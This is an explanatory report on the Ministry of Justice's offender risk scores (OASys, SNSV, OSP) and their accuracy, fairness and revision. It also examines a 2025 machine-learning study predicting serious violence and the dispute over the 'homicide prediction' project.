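HMPPS says its current scores work equally well for people with domestic abuse concerns. OVP2's average prediction was as accurate for this group as for others, but it was noticeably worse at ranking former perpetrators by their risk of further violence. The outcome was any proven violence, against anyone, so these figures don't measure how well the score predicts abuse of a partner.

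### When a group is too small to judge

Some of the published subgroup figures are based on too few reoffences to be reliable. Of the 926 people aged 60 and over, about three committed a proven serious violent reoffence. The longer version of SNSV had a C-index of 0.637 for this age group, which is "moderate" on the ministry's scale. In the June 2018 group it was 0.796, which is "excellent".

With three reoffenders, the C-index is roughly the average share of other people that each reoffender scored above. If the three scored above 90%, 70% and 31% of the others, the average would be 0.637. If the third had scored above 79% instead, it would be 0.797. One person's score can therefore change the result from "moderate" to "excellent". The June figure is not much more reliable, because it is based on only about five reoffenders.

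The reliability of a subgroup's C-index depends more on the number of reoffenders in it than on the number of people. For violence in general, about 136 people aged 60 and over reoffended, so the OVP2 figures for this age group are much more reliable. Craik and colleagues published no margins of error for any subgroup's C-index, so readers have to judge for themselves which ones are reliable.

### Can a score match the records and still be unfair?

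Critics object that the convictions and cautions used in all these tests depend on where the police look and whom the courts convict, as well as on who offends. In *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions* (2023), Hamilton and Ugwudike question the use of crime data in OASys because racially biased policing can bias the data and therefore the predictions. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs a social enterprise, told the civil liberties group Statewatch that Black people may appear to be a higher risk only because the police stop, search, arrest and charge them more often (*UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*).

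A validation study could miss this if, for example, two groups behaved the same way but the police watched one of them more closely.

| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Share of them whom the police catch and the courts convict | 50% | 75% |
| Proven reoffenders | 200 | 300 |
| Predicted rate | 20% | 30% |
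| Residual | 0 | 0 |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups. If the service gives extra supervision to anyone with a score above 25%, everyone in the heavily policed group gets it and nobody in the other group does, even though 40% of each group reoffends. The extra supervision may then uncover more of the heavily policed group's offences and widen the gap between the groups.

Past policing affects the criminal record that the formula uses, so predictions can differ between groups even when the formula doesn't include group membership. The 28-year-old man in the earlier OGP2 calculation had eight sanctions and a 55% predicted chance of reoffending. If he had done the same things but the police had caught him six times instead of eight, with the first still at age 16, his predicted chance would have been 49%.

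Officers' answers can introduce bias too. Several prisoners from ethnic minorities told Statewatch that assessors had recorded them as gang members without evidence. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, told a parliamentary committee that staff copy false information from one OASys report to the next, and that prisoners struggle to have it removed. These accounts show that such errors happen, but not how often, or how much they change the scores.

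The ministry's data give some indication that the interview answers did not generally push Black people's scores too high. OGRS4/V, which does not use the answers, overpredicted violence by 4.98 points for Black people and 3.66 for White people. OVP2, which does use them, was within about half a point for both groups. The two formulas differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, and it still relies on proven violence as the measure of actual violence.

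### The ministry's reply

The ministry told Computer Weekly that OASys does not use ethnicity as a direct predictor, that analysts revalidate the scores, and that it considers fairness and possible bias in the data when it develops new tools. It added that practitioners verify information and follow detailed scoring guidance, and that people can take complaints to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman. It did not respond to the magazine's question about entrenching structural discrimination.

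Leaving out ethnicity prevents two people with identical records from getting different scores because of their race, but it doesn't correct a record that uneven policing has already shaped. The Prison Reform Trust points out that other facts can act as a proxy for ethnicity, and that leaving ethnicity out can even make results more unequal. Ugwudike makes a similar criticism of predictive policing software, arguing that presenting it as "race-neutral" hides the inequalities that affect its design.

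Revalidation deals well with the criticism that the scores are out of date, and it revealed the errors for women, young people and Black people. It cannot resolve the objection about policing, because it checks predictions against the same kind of record. In the two-group example, another validation study would again find residuals of zero. Outside researchers cannot easily run a different test either, because they lack access to the data.

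The critics' case is also incomplete. Evidence of unequal policing does not establish how much it distorts a particular score, and lower accuracy in ranking Black people is not evidence that their scores are too high. Abandoning the scores would not solve the problem, because officers and judges read the same criminal records. Critics and defenders may also define fairness differently. When groups have different base rates, a well-calibrated score usually gives them different false positive rates.

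### Is the objection weaker for serious violence?

Some of the offences that OVP counts as violence are far more likely to lead to a conviction in areas that officers regularly patrol. These include resisting or obstructing a constable, drunkenness, minor public order offences, and even begging and sleeping out. Detection of serious violence, which includes murder, wounding and kidnap, depends less on where officers are because these offences usually leave a victim or a body.

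This difference allows a rough test of the claim that biased records made SNSV scores too high for Black people. If heavy policing of minor offences had inflated their criminal records, and the police and courts dealt with serious violence more evenly, SNSV should have predicted too much serious violence by Black people. It predicted too little, which is evidence against the claim.

The police and courts may also be more likely to convict Black people of serious violence. This could account for part of the gap between Black and White people with similar predictions, but the disparity would have to be very large to account for all of it. They would have to convict Black offenders about 1.65 times as often as White ones. If they convicted 40% of White people who committed such offences, for example, they would have to convict 66% of Black people who did. If they convicted more than about 60%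 of White offenders, unequal conviction rates could not explain the whole gap, because the rate for Black offenders would have to exceed 100%.

Prosecutors' charging decisions could also introduce bias. An attack counts as serious violence if they charge it as wounding, but only towards OVP if they charge it as assault causing actual bodily harm. If they charge wounding more readily when the defendant is Black, Black defendants' records will show more serious violence for the same behaviour. Records of several firearms offences on the serious list also depend partly on whom the police search.

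Black and Mixed people under supervision may also actually commit more serious violence than others with similar records, perhaps because they are younger on average or live in more dangerous places. The brief version of SNSV underpredicted serious violence by young people of all ethnicities, but the ministry's tables don't break down the results by age and ethnicity together, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to age.

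The objection is therefore weaker for serious violence than for violence in general, but it still partly holds. To test it properly, analysts would need to compare convictions with evidence that depends less on the police, such as hospital records of injuries and victims' accounts of who attacked them. Without that comparison, the ministry has good reason to investigate why the score was too low for Black people before raising their scores to match conviction records.

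## The sexual reoffending scores: how they went wrong and were revised

The largest errors in the Ministry of Justice's 2024 test were in the two scores for sexual reoffending. Both predicted far fewer reoffences than occurred, and the score for contact offences also ranked men less well than in an earlier study. Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, traced the problem mainly to offences such as online grooming, which were rare in the data used to build the scores.

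### What the scores predict

The OASys Sexual reoffending Predictor (OSP) covers adult men with a sexual or sexually motivated offence on their record, even one committed in childhood. Its contact scale (OSP/C) and images scale (OSP/I) use only static factors.

OSP/C gives up to 64 points for seven factors. The Ministry of Justice (2024) lists them in a technical appendix with the same title as the study:

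| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Sanctions for contact offences against adults | 5 each, up to 15 |
| Sanctions for contact offences against children | 3 each, up to 9 |
| Sanctions for other non-contact offences, such as exposure | 2 each, up to 6 |
| Age on entering the community | 14 at 18–20, falling by 1 every three years to 0 at 60 |
| Age at last sexual sanction | 0 if under 16, 5 if 16 or 17, 10 if older |
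| Any previous criminal record | 6 |
| Current contact offence against a stranger | 4 |

A man is low risk if he has up to 21 points, medium if he has 22 to 29, high if he has 30 to 35, and very high if he has 36 or more. OSP/I counts only sanctions for indecent images. A man with none is low risk, a man with one is medium, and a man with two or more is high.

### Why OSP replaced Risk Matrix 2000/s

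Prisons, probation and the police previously used Risk Matrix 2000/s, a seven-item tool that gave each man a single rating for sexual reoffending of any kind. It did not cover men who had committed all their sexual offences before they were 16. OSP replaced it in prisons and probation from 1 March 2021, under HMPPS's *Implementation and use of OASys Sexual reoffending Predictor (OSP) Policy Framework*.

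*Comparing two predictors of sexual recidivism* (Howard and Wakeling, 2021) tested both tools on 2,728 men released from prison between 2003 and 2008. The follow-up for contact offences averaged four and a half years.

| Proven reoffence | Risk Matrix 2000/s, C-index | OSP/C bands, C-index | OSP/I bands, C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact sexual offence | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.491 |
| Indecent images | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.742 |

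The full 64-point version of OSP/C did better still on contact offences, at 0.763. OSP/I was clearly better than the old tool at predicting image offences. But Howard and Wakeling estimated that merging its four bands into three, as HMPPS later did, would lower its C-index to about 0.72.

The advantage for contact offences was less certain. OSP/C beat Risk Matrix 2000/s in 887 of 1,000 random resamples of the men, which falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. In a trial with 22 users, staff could also score OSP faster. These were reasonable grounds for switching, but Howard had helped to develop OSP, and none of the men in the comparison had left prison after 2008.

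### Good ranking, wrong percentages

Craik and colleagues tested OSP on 5,921 men with a sexual offending history who started supervision in the second half of 2018. OSP/C predicted that 1.05% would have a proven contact sexual reoffence within two years, but 2.16% did. For indecent image offences, OSP/I predicted a rate of 0.84%, but the actual rate was 1.50%. The C-index was 0.676 for contact offences and 0.857 for image offences.

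The images score therefore ranked men very well but gave them the wrong probabilities. The predicted rates below follow from the study's residuals and odds ratios, and are approximate for the low and medium bands.

| OSP/I band | Men | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,792 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 896 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| High | 233 | 5.8% | 15.5% |

The high band contained 4% of the men and 40% of those who reoffended with images, so an officer could have relied on it to decide whose devices to check first. But 6% was a badly wrong estimate of the chance that a man in this band would reoffend.

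The percentages also contributed to the Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR) score. A man with two image sanctions and little other risk could have an RSR score of about 6%, which is in the medium band, although men with his OSP/I rating reoffended at more than twice the 6.9% threshold for the high band.

OSP/C predicted too little reoffending in every risk band. In the very high band, it predicted 4.0% and the actual rate was 8.3%. It also ranked men by risk much less accurately than the 2021 study had suggested.

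### Which offences the contact score missed

The Sexual Offences Act 2003 created offences such as grooming a child and inciting a child to engage in sexual activity. The Serious Crime Act 2015 added sexual communication with a child. Men can commit many of these offences entirely online. In its guidance, HMPPS nevertheless told staff to count them as contact offences, reasoning that they were attempts at contact and could lead to physical abuse.

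Emeagi and colleagues checked whether these offences belonged with rape and sexual assault by looking at which sexual offences tended to appear together at men's latest sanction. Grooming, inciting, sexual communication, making a child watch sexual activity and arranging child sexual offences formed a cluster, which the researchers called indirect contact. They then tested OSP/C separately on each type of reoffence, using the 22,231 men with a sexual offending history who were under supervision on 30 June 2018.

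| Contact reoffence within two years | Men who committed it | C-index of OSP/C |
|---|---|---|
| Against an adult | 129 | 0.784 |
| Direct, against a child | 40 | 0.666 |
| Indirect, against a child | 154 | 0.596 |
| Any of these | 304 | 0.678 |

Half of the men with a contact reoffence had committed an indirect contact offence, the type that OSP/C ranked little better than chance, though some had committed more than one type. The poor ranking was partly due to how OSP/C awarded points. Men tended to repeat the same kind of offence: 2.5% of those with an indirect contact sanction committed another such offence, compared with 0.4% of the rest. But OSP/C gave only three points for an indirect contact sanction and five for a contact offence against an adult, even though the latter was associated with a lower risk of indirect reoffending.

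Indirect offences also explain why the prediction was too low for this group as a whole. OSP/C predicted a contact reoffending rate of 0.95%, but the actual rate was 1.37%. The rate for direct contact offences alone was 0.73%, slightly below the prediction.

OSP/C predicted a contact reoffending rate of 1.27% for the 374 Black men starting supervision, but the actual rate was 4.01%. In the June 2018 group, 29 of the 33 Black men with a contact reoffence had offended against adults, so the earlier explanation, indirect offences against children, is unlikely to account for much of the gap. The ministry did not publish a check of the revised percentages by ethnicity.

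The Ministry of Justice suggests that lower reoffending rates also reduced the C-index. When its analysts applied the reoffending rates from the 2021 study to the men in each 2018 band, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.72. This is weak evidence, because an equal percentage fall in every band would have left the AUC almost unchanged. The AUC rose because the bands differed more in the earlier study, where the very high band's rate was 18 times the low band's, compared with about nine times in the later one. The calculation is therefore mostly another measure of the loss of accuracy. It also compares five-year rates from the earlier study with two-year rates from the later one.

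### The two revised scores

OSP/DC (direct contact) replaced OSP/C. It has the same factors, points and bands, but indirect contact offences no longer add points or count as the reoffending it predicts. Those offences moved to OSP/IIC (images and indirect contact), which replaced OSP/I and counts sanctions for either type of offence.

Suppose a court convicts a man of 30 with no criminal record of sending sexual messages to a child he knows. Under the old rules, he scored 3 points for a contact offence against a child, 10 for his age and 10 for having offended as an adult. His total of 23 made him medium risk for contact offences, and he was low risk for images. Under the new rules, he loses the 3 points, which makes him low risk for direct contact and medium risk for images and indirect contact.

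The figures below compare the banded scores, which are what officers use, on the same 22,231 men:

| Proven reoffence within two years | Old score | C-index | New score | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact, adult or child | OSP/C | 0.743 | OSP/DC | 0.743 |
| Indirect contact with a child | OSP/C | 0.584 | OSP/IIC | 0.688 |
| Indecent images | OSP/I | 0.786 | OSP/IIC | 0.786 |
| Images or indirect contact | OSP/I | 0.720 | OSP/IIC | 0.757 |

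The old contact score predicted direct contact offences just as well as the new one does. Emeagi and colleagues describe a rise from 0.664 to 0.743 as "a substantial improvement in predictive performance", but the lower figure is for the old score predicting all contact offences, and the higher one is for the new score predicting direct contact offences only. They acknowledge that the rise came from narrowing the outcome rather than changing the score. The new score's gain was in predicting indirect contact offences, where it put about 105 more of every 1,000 pairs of men in the right order than the old score did.

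Direct contact offences against children are still hard to predict. OSP/DC's C-index for them was 0.635, with a wide margin of error (0.54 to 0.72) because only 40 men committed one. That was also too few to build a separate score.

The analysts also tried a 40-point score for indirect contact alone. It ranked men better than OSP/IIC (0.761 against 0.697) when both used their full range of values, but the advantage disappeared once the analysts grouped the points into bands. They had also built and tested the new score on the same men.

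### New percentages

The ministry also estimated new probabilities for RSR from the June 2018 group. For direct contact, the formula is:

z = −8.633 + 0.160 × OSP/DC points − 0.031 × months without an offence

The man in the example has 20 points, so z is −5.43 at the start of supervision and his probability is 0.4%. For images and indirect contact he gets a flat 3.3%, the rate for men with one such sanction. Men with two or more get 10.3%.

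On data held back from the fitting, the direct contact formula predicted a rate of 0.9%. The actual rate was 0.7%, and chance could explain the difference. The flat rates come directly from the 2018 reoffending figures, so they can only be tested properly on later data.

The formula implies that a medium-risk man's probability of reoffending falls by more than 80% over five years without an offence, whereas earlier research suggested it halves. The data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 20% to 97%, so the analysts recommended keeping the existing rule, which lowers a man's contact band by one level after five offence-free years.

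They proposed no such reduction for OSP/IIC because they found no statistically significant fall in risk. Risk may still fall over time. Among men with one image or indirect contact sanction, the estimated odds of reoffending fell by about 20% a year, but the result was too uncertain to rule out chance.

### How the new scores came into use

The Ministry of Justice published the accuracy test and the study of OSP in February 2024. HMPPS adopted both new scores in its policy addendum to *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* and expected to have them running within ten weeks. It decided against keeping the old scores and just warning officers which offences they predicted badly.

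Officers kept using the old scores in the meantime. HMPPS argued that the gaps between predicted and actual rates did not undermine how it managed men by risk band. This is fair for OSP's own bands, which depend on points or sanctions rather than percentages, but wrong for RSR's, which are ranges of percentages. The argument also does not address the poor ranking for indirect contact offences.

A freedom-of-information reply published by Statewatch later described the OSP update as the one significant change to OASys in the previous 18 months. HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance v3.3* (2026) dates the switch to the new names in its own text to January 2026, almost two years after the decision. Two months later HMPPS introduced the current Sexual Reoffending Predictor (SRP), which still has a separate direct contact scale and still uses static information, according to the CSA Centre's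 *What information does the Probation Service hold that may be useful?*

### How long the fault lasted

OSP was out of date before HMPPS introduced it. Its developers used assessments completed by March 2008, and the 2021 comparison used men released by 2008, so neither could show how it would perform with a large number of online offences. The men in the 2024 test were already under supervision in 2018, so the mismatch existed more than two years before OSP's launch in March 2021. Officers then used the scores for about three years before the revision.

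The revision most clearly affected men whom OSP/I had rated too low. In the June 2018 group, the new rules moved 2,086 men from the low band for images to the medium or high band for images and indirect contact. About 3% of them committed one of these offences within two years, compared with 0.4% of those who stayed in the low band. Officers may have supervised some of these men too lightly, which may have harmed the children they went on to target. OSP/C overstated other men's risk of direct contact offending, and the new rules reduced the number in the top two contact bands by 321.

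Slow courts make this kind of fault hard to catch. In late 2022 the median time from a sexual offence to a conviction was 769 days, so a two-year follow-up takes more than four years to produce usable results. Analysts could have been warned earlier by the men's records alone. The share of supervised men with a sexual offending history who had an indirect contact sanction rose from 13% in June 2018 to 19% in June 2022. That rise is a good reason to check a score built when such sanctions were rare, though it does not prove that the score has failed.

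The ministry does not appear to have published a test of the revised scores on later data. It could apply them retrospectively to the 22,403 men under supervision in June 2022, whose two-year follow-up ended in June 2024. If the ministry allows as much time for court cases to finish as it did in the last study, the data would have been ready to analyse from about November 2026.

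## Machine learning against the existing score: the Ministry of Justice study of serious violence

The OASys scores add up weighted facts using a formula whose general form analysts chose in advance. Machine-learning algorithms can find much of that form from the data, including thresholds and combinations of factors that nobody thought to look for. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether such algorithms, with far more data, could improve the prediction of serious violence. It found that they could, but only by a tiny margin, and that prison records made more difference than the choice of algorithm.

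### An earlier neural network

An earlier, much smaller study had seemed far more promising. For a doctoral thesis commissioned by County Durham's probation service, *Breaking the ‘Glass Ceiling’ of Risk Prediction in Recidivism*, Pearson (2011) applied a neural network to the OASys records of 4,048 people on probation.

A simple neural network passes the recorded facts through a middle layer of units. Each unit works like a small logistic regression, and a final unit combines their results. The computer adjusts all the weights together, so a middle unit can end up responding to a particular combination, such as heavy drinking by someone with a short criminal record.

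The network reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for the best conventional method. By removing variables, Pearson found that the conventional model depended mainly on OGRS and a few other items, while the network used a wide range.

An AUC of 0.98 is hard to believe, because reoffending depends partly on events after the assessment. In the ministry's 2024 test, the best score for predicting any reoffending had an AUC of about 0.76. An AUC as high as 0.98 often comes from a leak, where something in the data reveals the outcome, such as an answer that an officer updated after the new offence. Pearson's result would need repeating on people from another area and a later period before anyone could rely on it.

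### 274,811 people and nine years

The newer study began in 2021, when the then prime minister asked the ministry whether sharing more data between police and probation would improve assessments of serious violence. Setchi and colleagues selected 274,811 people who had at least one conviction and a full OASys assessment before 1 January 2015. About 91% were men, the median age was 33, and 64% had committed at least one violent offence.

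The data came from six sources:

| Source | What it records | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Delius, OASys and Nomis | Probation supervision, assessment answers, and sentences and incidents in prison | 586 |
| Police National Computer | Convictions and cautions | 312 |
| Greater Manchester Police and West Midlands Police | Local records, including dropped charges and incidents that led to no charge | 244 |

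After processing, the team had more than 1,500 numerical variables. They cut these to 142 and based their main comparison on the 40 that helped most.

The outcome was a conviction for serious non-sexual violence during the nine years to 1 January 2024. It covered murder, manslaughter, wounding, arson endangering life and possessing a firearm with intent to endanger life. Of the whole group, 4.2% had such a conviction (4.5% of men and 1.9% of women).

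The long follow-up produced more cases of a rare outcome, but it made the dynamic factors almost useless. The team used each person's latest OASys answers from before 2015, and many of them were already years old. For example, a man's drinking in 2011 is poor evidence of what he will do in 2023. The study therefore can't show how much an up-to-date interview adds.

Setchi and colleagues excluded people who died, were deported or spent at least 90% of the nine years in custody. The custody limit removed some of the gravest offences, because a man who killed someone in March 2015, went straight to prison and was still there in 2024 would be left out. A man who spent 80% of the period in prison and had no new conviction was counted as not having reoffended, just like a man who was free throughout.

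### From decision trees to Explainable Boosting Machines

A decision tree splits people into groups by a series of conditions. The algorithm tries each variable and each possible cut-off, and keeps the split that best separates people who reoffended from people who did not. It then repeats the search within each group. An invented tree for 1,000 men might end with these groups:

| Group | Men | Later convicted of serious violence | Rate |
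|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, assaulted staff in prison | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Under 25, did not | 160 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 25 or over | 800 | 29 | 3.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |

The tree picks out young men who assaulted staff, and no analyst has to suggest that combination. But a single small tree is crude, because it gives everyone in a group the same risk. A tree with hundreds of branches fits chance patterns in the data that will not recur among new people.

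Gradient boosting builds a score from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it:

1. Start every man at the base rate. Here that is 4.5%, which corresponds to a z of −3.06 in the logistic formula.
2. Calculate each man's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus his predicted probability. It is 0.955 for a man with a later conviction and −0.045 for a man without one.
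3. Grow a small tree that puts men with similar errors together.
4. Calculate a correction to z for each group, and apply only a fraction of it.
5. Return to step 2 with the new predictions, and stop when accuracy on other people's records no longer improves.

The starting prediction for the group of 40 was 1.8 convictions, but there were 7. The usual correction divides the total error by the sum of p(1 − p) over the group, which gives 5.2 / (40 × 0.045 × 0.955), or about 3.0. Applying all of it would raise the men's probability to 49%, far above their actual rate. Applying a tenth raises it from 4.5% to 6.0%, and later trees close more of the gap. XGBoost, one of the programs in the study, is a widely used version of this method with extra safeguards against extreme corrections.

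An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) follows the same procedure, but at first each tree can use only one variable. The algorithm goes through the variables in turn, over and over, in very small steps. All the trees for age then add up to a curve that shows how much each age contributes to z, and every other variable gets a curve of its own:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ) + terms for selected pairs of variables

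In a logistic regression, each f is a straight line unless an analyst adds terms to make it curve, as the developers of OGP2 did with its four age terms. An EBM learns the shape of each f from the data. It can also detect pairs of variables that matter in combination and add a term for each pair.

Because the EBM's contributions add up, an analyst can see which facts raised a man's score and by how much. The analyst can also change a curve that makes no sense, such as one with a sudden jump in risk at 47 based on a handful of cases. XGBoost's trees mix several variables, so its predictions are harder to explain. Setchi and colleagues preferred the EBM for these reasons. However, an officer or a prisoner would find 40 curves and several pairs much harder to check than a 100-point scale.

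The prison service already uses a smaller EBM. According to the public record for HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, it estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year, using age and seven facts about time and assaults in custody. Staff see how much of the estimate comes from age and how much from past violence. The estimate also feeds into the tool staff use to choose a prisoner's security category. HMPPS trained the model on a 2023 snapshot of prisoners and tested it on other snapshots, including one from 2019. It predicted violence better than a simple assault rate, but testing on earlier prisoners is weak evidence of how well it predicts violence among later ones.

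### Why the researchers used the precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, at every possible cut-off. A common way to calculate the area under the curve (AUCPR) is to average the precision at each reoffender's place in the ranking. Suppose a score ranks ten people, and the two who reoffend come first and fourth. Precision is 100% for the first person alone and 50% for the first four, two of whom reoffend. The average of these two figures gives an AUCPR of 0.75.

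The ordinary AUC for this list is 0.875, because the score ranks the reoffender higher in 14 of the 16 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. Adding 90 non-reoffenders whom the score ranks at the bottom raises the AUC to 0.99, although the officer still finds the same people at the top. The AUCPR stays at 0.75.

This is a good reason to prefer the AUCPR when nearly 96% of people have no conviction for the outcome. Setchi and colleagues gave a similar reason, that the AUCPR penalises errors about the rarer event more heavily.

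A drawback of the AUCPR is that it depends on the base rate. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 in any population, but their AUCPR equals the base rate, which was 0.045 for men in this study and 0.019 for women. For men, an AUCPR of 0.139 is therefore about three times that of random scores. That figure can't be compared with the C-index of 0.751 that Craik and colleagues found for the longer version of SNSV, the serious violence part of RSR. The study also doesn't report calibration.

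### How much the algorithm mattered

The team built separate models for men and women. These are the results for men:

| Model | AUCPR |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.045 |
| EBM without prison records | 0.133 ± 0.002 |
| Logistic regression, 40 variables | 0.137 ± 0.003 |
| EBM, 40 variables | 0.139 ± 0.002 |
| XGBoost, 40 variables | 0.140 ± 0.002 |

Averaged over the possible cut-offs, about 139 of every 1,000 men whom the EBM flagged had a later conviction, compared with 137 for logistic regression. Setchi and colleagues reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.003. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equally good.)

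The researchers divided 85% of the people into five parts, or folds. They trained each model on four folds and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every fold had served as the test, which produced five pairs of results. One weakness of their t-test is that it assumes the differences within the five pairs are independent. Any two of the training sets shared three-quarters of their people, so the test understates the uncertainty. A common correction for this overlap reduces the t-value from 5.24 to about 3.5.

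The published p-value is also one-sided, meaning that it tests only whether the EBM is better. With the correction and a two-sided test, p is about 0.025. A second test, which uses only the ranks of the five differences, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.03, or 1 in 32, which is the chance of the EBM winning all five rounds if each were a coin toss. The two-sided figure is 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold but is the lowest this test can give with five rounds.

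The researchers also tuned each model's settings to get the highest AUCPR on these same folds, which tends to favour methods with more settings to adjust, such as boosting. They set aside the remaining 15% of people, including about 37,000 men, as a test set, but published no comparison of the three algorithms on it. The EBM probably has a small advantage, since it scored highest in every round and the team found a similar pattern with other numbers of variables, but the advantage is too small to matter much to an officer.

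Removing the prison records lowered the EBM's AUCPR by 0.006, three times its lead over logistic regression. Logistic regression with prison records (0.137) did better than an EBM without them (0.133). A service that could make only one improvement should therefore link the prison data and keep using logistic regression.

Violence in custody, especially against staff, was the most precise warning sign for men. Men under 25 who had assaulted staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. SNSV does not use such incidents. Adding them would not improve predictions for the quarter of the group who had never been in custody, and it would make the score depend partly on what prison staff decide to record.

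Measures of criminal history that weighted offences by recency and seriousness also did better than simple counts. The existing scores use counts because officers have to work them out from a printout of the person's record. If a computer did this work, a logistic regression could use the weighted measures too.

### Did the new models beat the existing score?

Setchi and colleagues state that all three models performed better than SNSV but give no figures for the comparison, so readers can't tell whether the difference was large or as small as the gap between the new models. The study's main performance table uses a cut-off chosen to match SNSV's, so adding a column for SNSV would have shown the size of the difference.

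The test also favoured the new models over SNSV in several ways. SNSV predicts reoffending within two years, while the test covered nine. Its developers had used earlier data and a different list of offences, which included abduction and aggravated burglary in a home. The team trained the new models on people from the same group as those in the test, over the same nine years and with the same definition of violence.

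The longer follow-up may not have made SNSV's ranking much less accurate, because people likely to be violent within two years are probably also more likely to be violent within nine. But under these conditions, a new formula should predict better than an old one even if its algorithm is no better. The ministry could compare the algorithms fairly by re-estimating the weights of SNSV's factors on the 2015 group, fitting an EBM with the same factors, and testing both on people from a later year.

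### What a high-risk label would have meant

The 40-variable EBMs gave these results at the cut-off chosen to match SNSV's. "Building data" means the records used to develop the models, and "test data" means the 15% of records set aside.

| | Men, building data | Men, test data | Women, building data | Women, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that were correct | 93.3% | 93.5% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
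| Correct if everyone is labelled low risk | 95.5% | 95.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Precision | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Share of low-risk labels that were correct | 96.2% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.3% |

The second row follows from the base rates and is not in the study. Calling everyone low risk would be right more often than the models were, so their accuracy of around 94% is not evidence that they work.

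Precision is more informative. In the test data, 18% of the men whom the model labelled high risk had a later conviction for serious violence, four times the average for men. The other 82% had no such conviction, although they had nine years in which to offend. The figures for the building data imply that the model labelled about 4% of men high risk and missed about five in six of those later convicted of serious violence.

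Setchi and colleagues summarise the precision as roughly 1 in 5 for men and 1 in 15 for women. The figure for women matches the average of the precision in the building data (about 1 in 11) and the test data (about 1 in 22). The test result is the better guide to how the model would perform on new women, but it is very uncertain because it rests on so few cases. If 1.9% of the roughly 3,800 women in the test data had a later conviction, the model flagged around 140 women, of whom six or seven were later convicted.

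The women's test figure of 96.3% for correct low-risk labels also can't be right if the base rate was 1.9%. If 96.3% of those labels were correct, 3.7% of the women labelled low risk had a conviction. The rate among women labelled high risk was 4.5%, so the rate for all the women would have to be between 3.7% and 4.5%, about double the 1.9% in the study. The men's test figure of 97.0% is inconsistent with the rest of the table too, though by less. The ministry should check these results before anyone uses them to argue for or against a new score.

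### The fairness check

The models did not use ethnicity, but the team used it to compare false positive rates across Asian, Black, Mixed, White and other ethnic groups. They report that the rates agreed within the margins of error after adjusting for differences in base rates and other variables, such as age. They did not publish the rates or the margins of error.

Adjusting for criminal records can hide the disparity that critics are worried about. Suppose the model wrongly flags 6% of Black men and 3% of White men who do not reoffend, and Black men's longer records account for the whole difference. The gap would disappear when comparing men with similar records, but Black men who do not reoffend would still be twice as likely to be wrongly flagged overall. If uneven policing had lengthened their records, the adjustment would remove the effect of that policing too. Small groups can also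 pass the check more easily because their results have wide margins of error.

Setchi and colleagues also looked for variables that could stand in for ethnicity and found that none correlated strongly with it. But forty variables with weak correlations can together still reveal a good deal about ethnicity. A false positive rate also cannot show whether a model predicts too little serious violence by Black people, as Craik and colleagues found SNSV did. Detecting that requires comparing predicted and actual rates for each group.

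### Did police data help?

The study found no evidence of the benefit the prime minister had originally asked about. The two forces' records covered about 8% of the group, or roughly 23,000 people. Adding these records to the EBM did not improve its AUCPR, probably because they largely repeated information the model already had.

A model for men that used only local police data had a similar AUCPR to the model that used every source, but with much wider margins of error. There were too few women to build a police-only model for women. The most important variables mostly described the person's criminal history. They included involvement in an incident outside the person's own probation area, age, arrests for assault, and crimes in which someone was injured with a weapon.

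This is only weak evidence that police data are useless. The forces supplied much less data than the researchers had expected, because retention rules had required them to delete old records. The researchers also left out callouts to addresses, including those for domestic abuse, for ethical reasons and because they lacked resources. Many of the twelve senior probation officers interviewed for the study said that news of recent arrests and callouts helps them manage a case. For that purpose, the news has to reach them within days, but it doesn't have to improve a nine-year forecast.

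### The dispute over "homicide prediction"

The project became public eight months before the study did. On 8 April 2025 Statewatch published documents obtained under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported that the government was creating a tool to identify people most likely to kill. The documents called it the Homicide Prediction Project, but the ministry had since renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to Statewatch.

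The ministry's agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch reported that they included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The agreement also covered "health markers" for addiction, self-harm, disability and similar matters, which the ministry expected to be strong predictors. The documents included a reference to the system's "future operationalisation". Statewatch's researcher Sofia Lyall called the project "chilling and dystopian" and said it would build in bias against racialised and low-income communities. The next day Big Brother Watch (2025), another civil liberties group, demanded that the project end immediately.

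The ministry told Computer Weekly that the project was for research only and would not produce a specific tool for operational use, though the findings might inform other tools. It also said it had so far used data only on people with at least one conviction.

The published study supports the ministry on the last point, since everyone in it had a conviction before 2015. This does not contradict Statewatch's account of the agreement, because a police force can share records of many more people than the analysts use. Campaigners had good reason to object to the sharing of victims' and witnesses' data, whether or not it was used in a model.

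The model probably predicts mostly wounding and other serious but non-fatal violence, so "murder prediction" is a poor description of it. Setchi and colleagues estimate that courts in England and Wales convict people of homicide or similar violence more than 4,600 times a year, while there are about 600 homicides. The rule about time in custody also left out some people who killed early in the follow-up.

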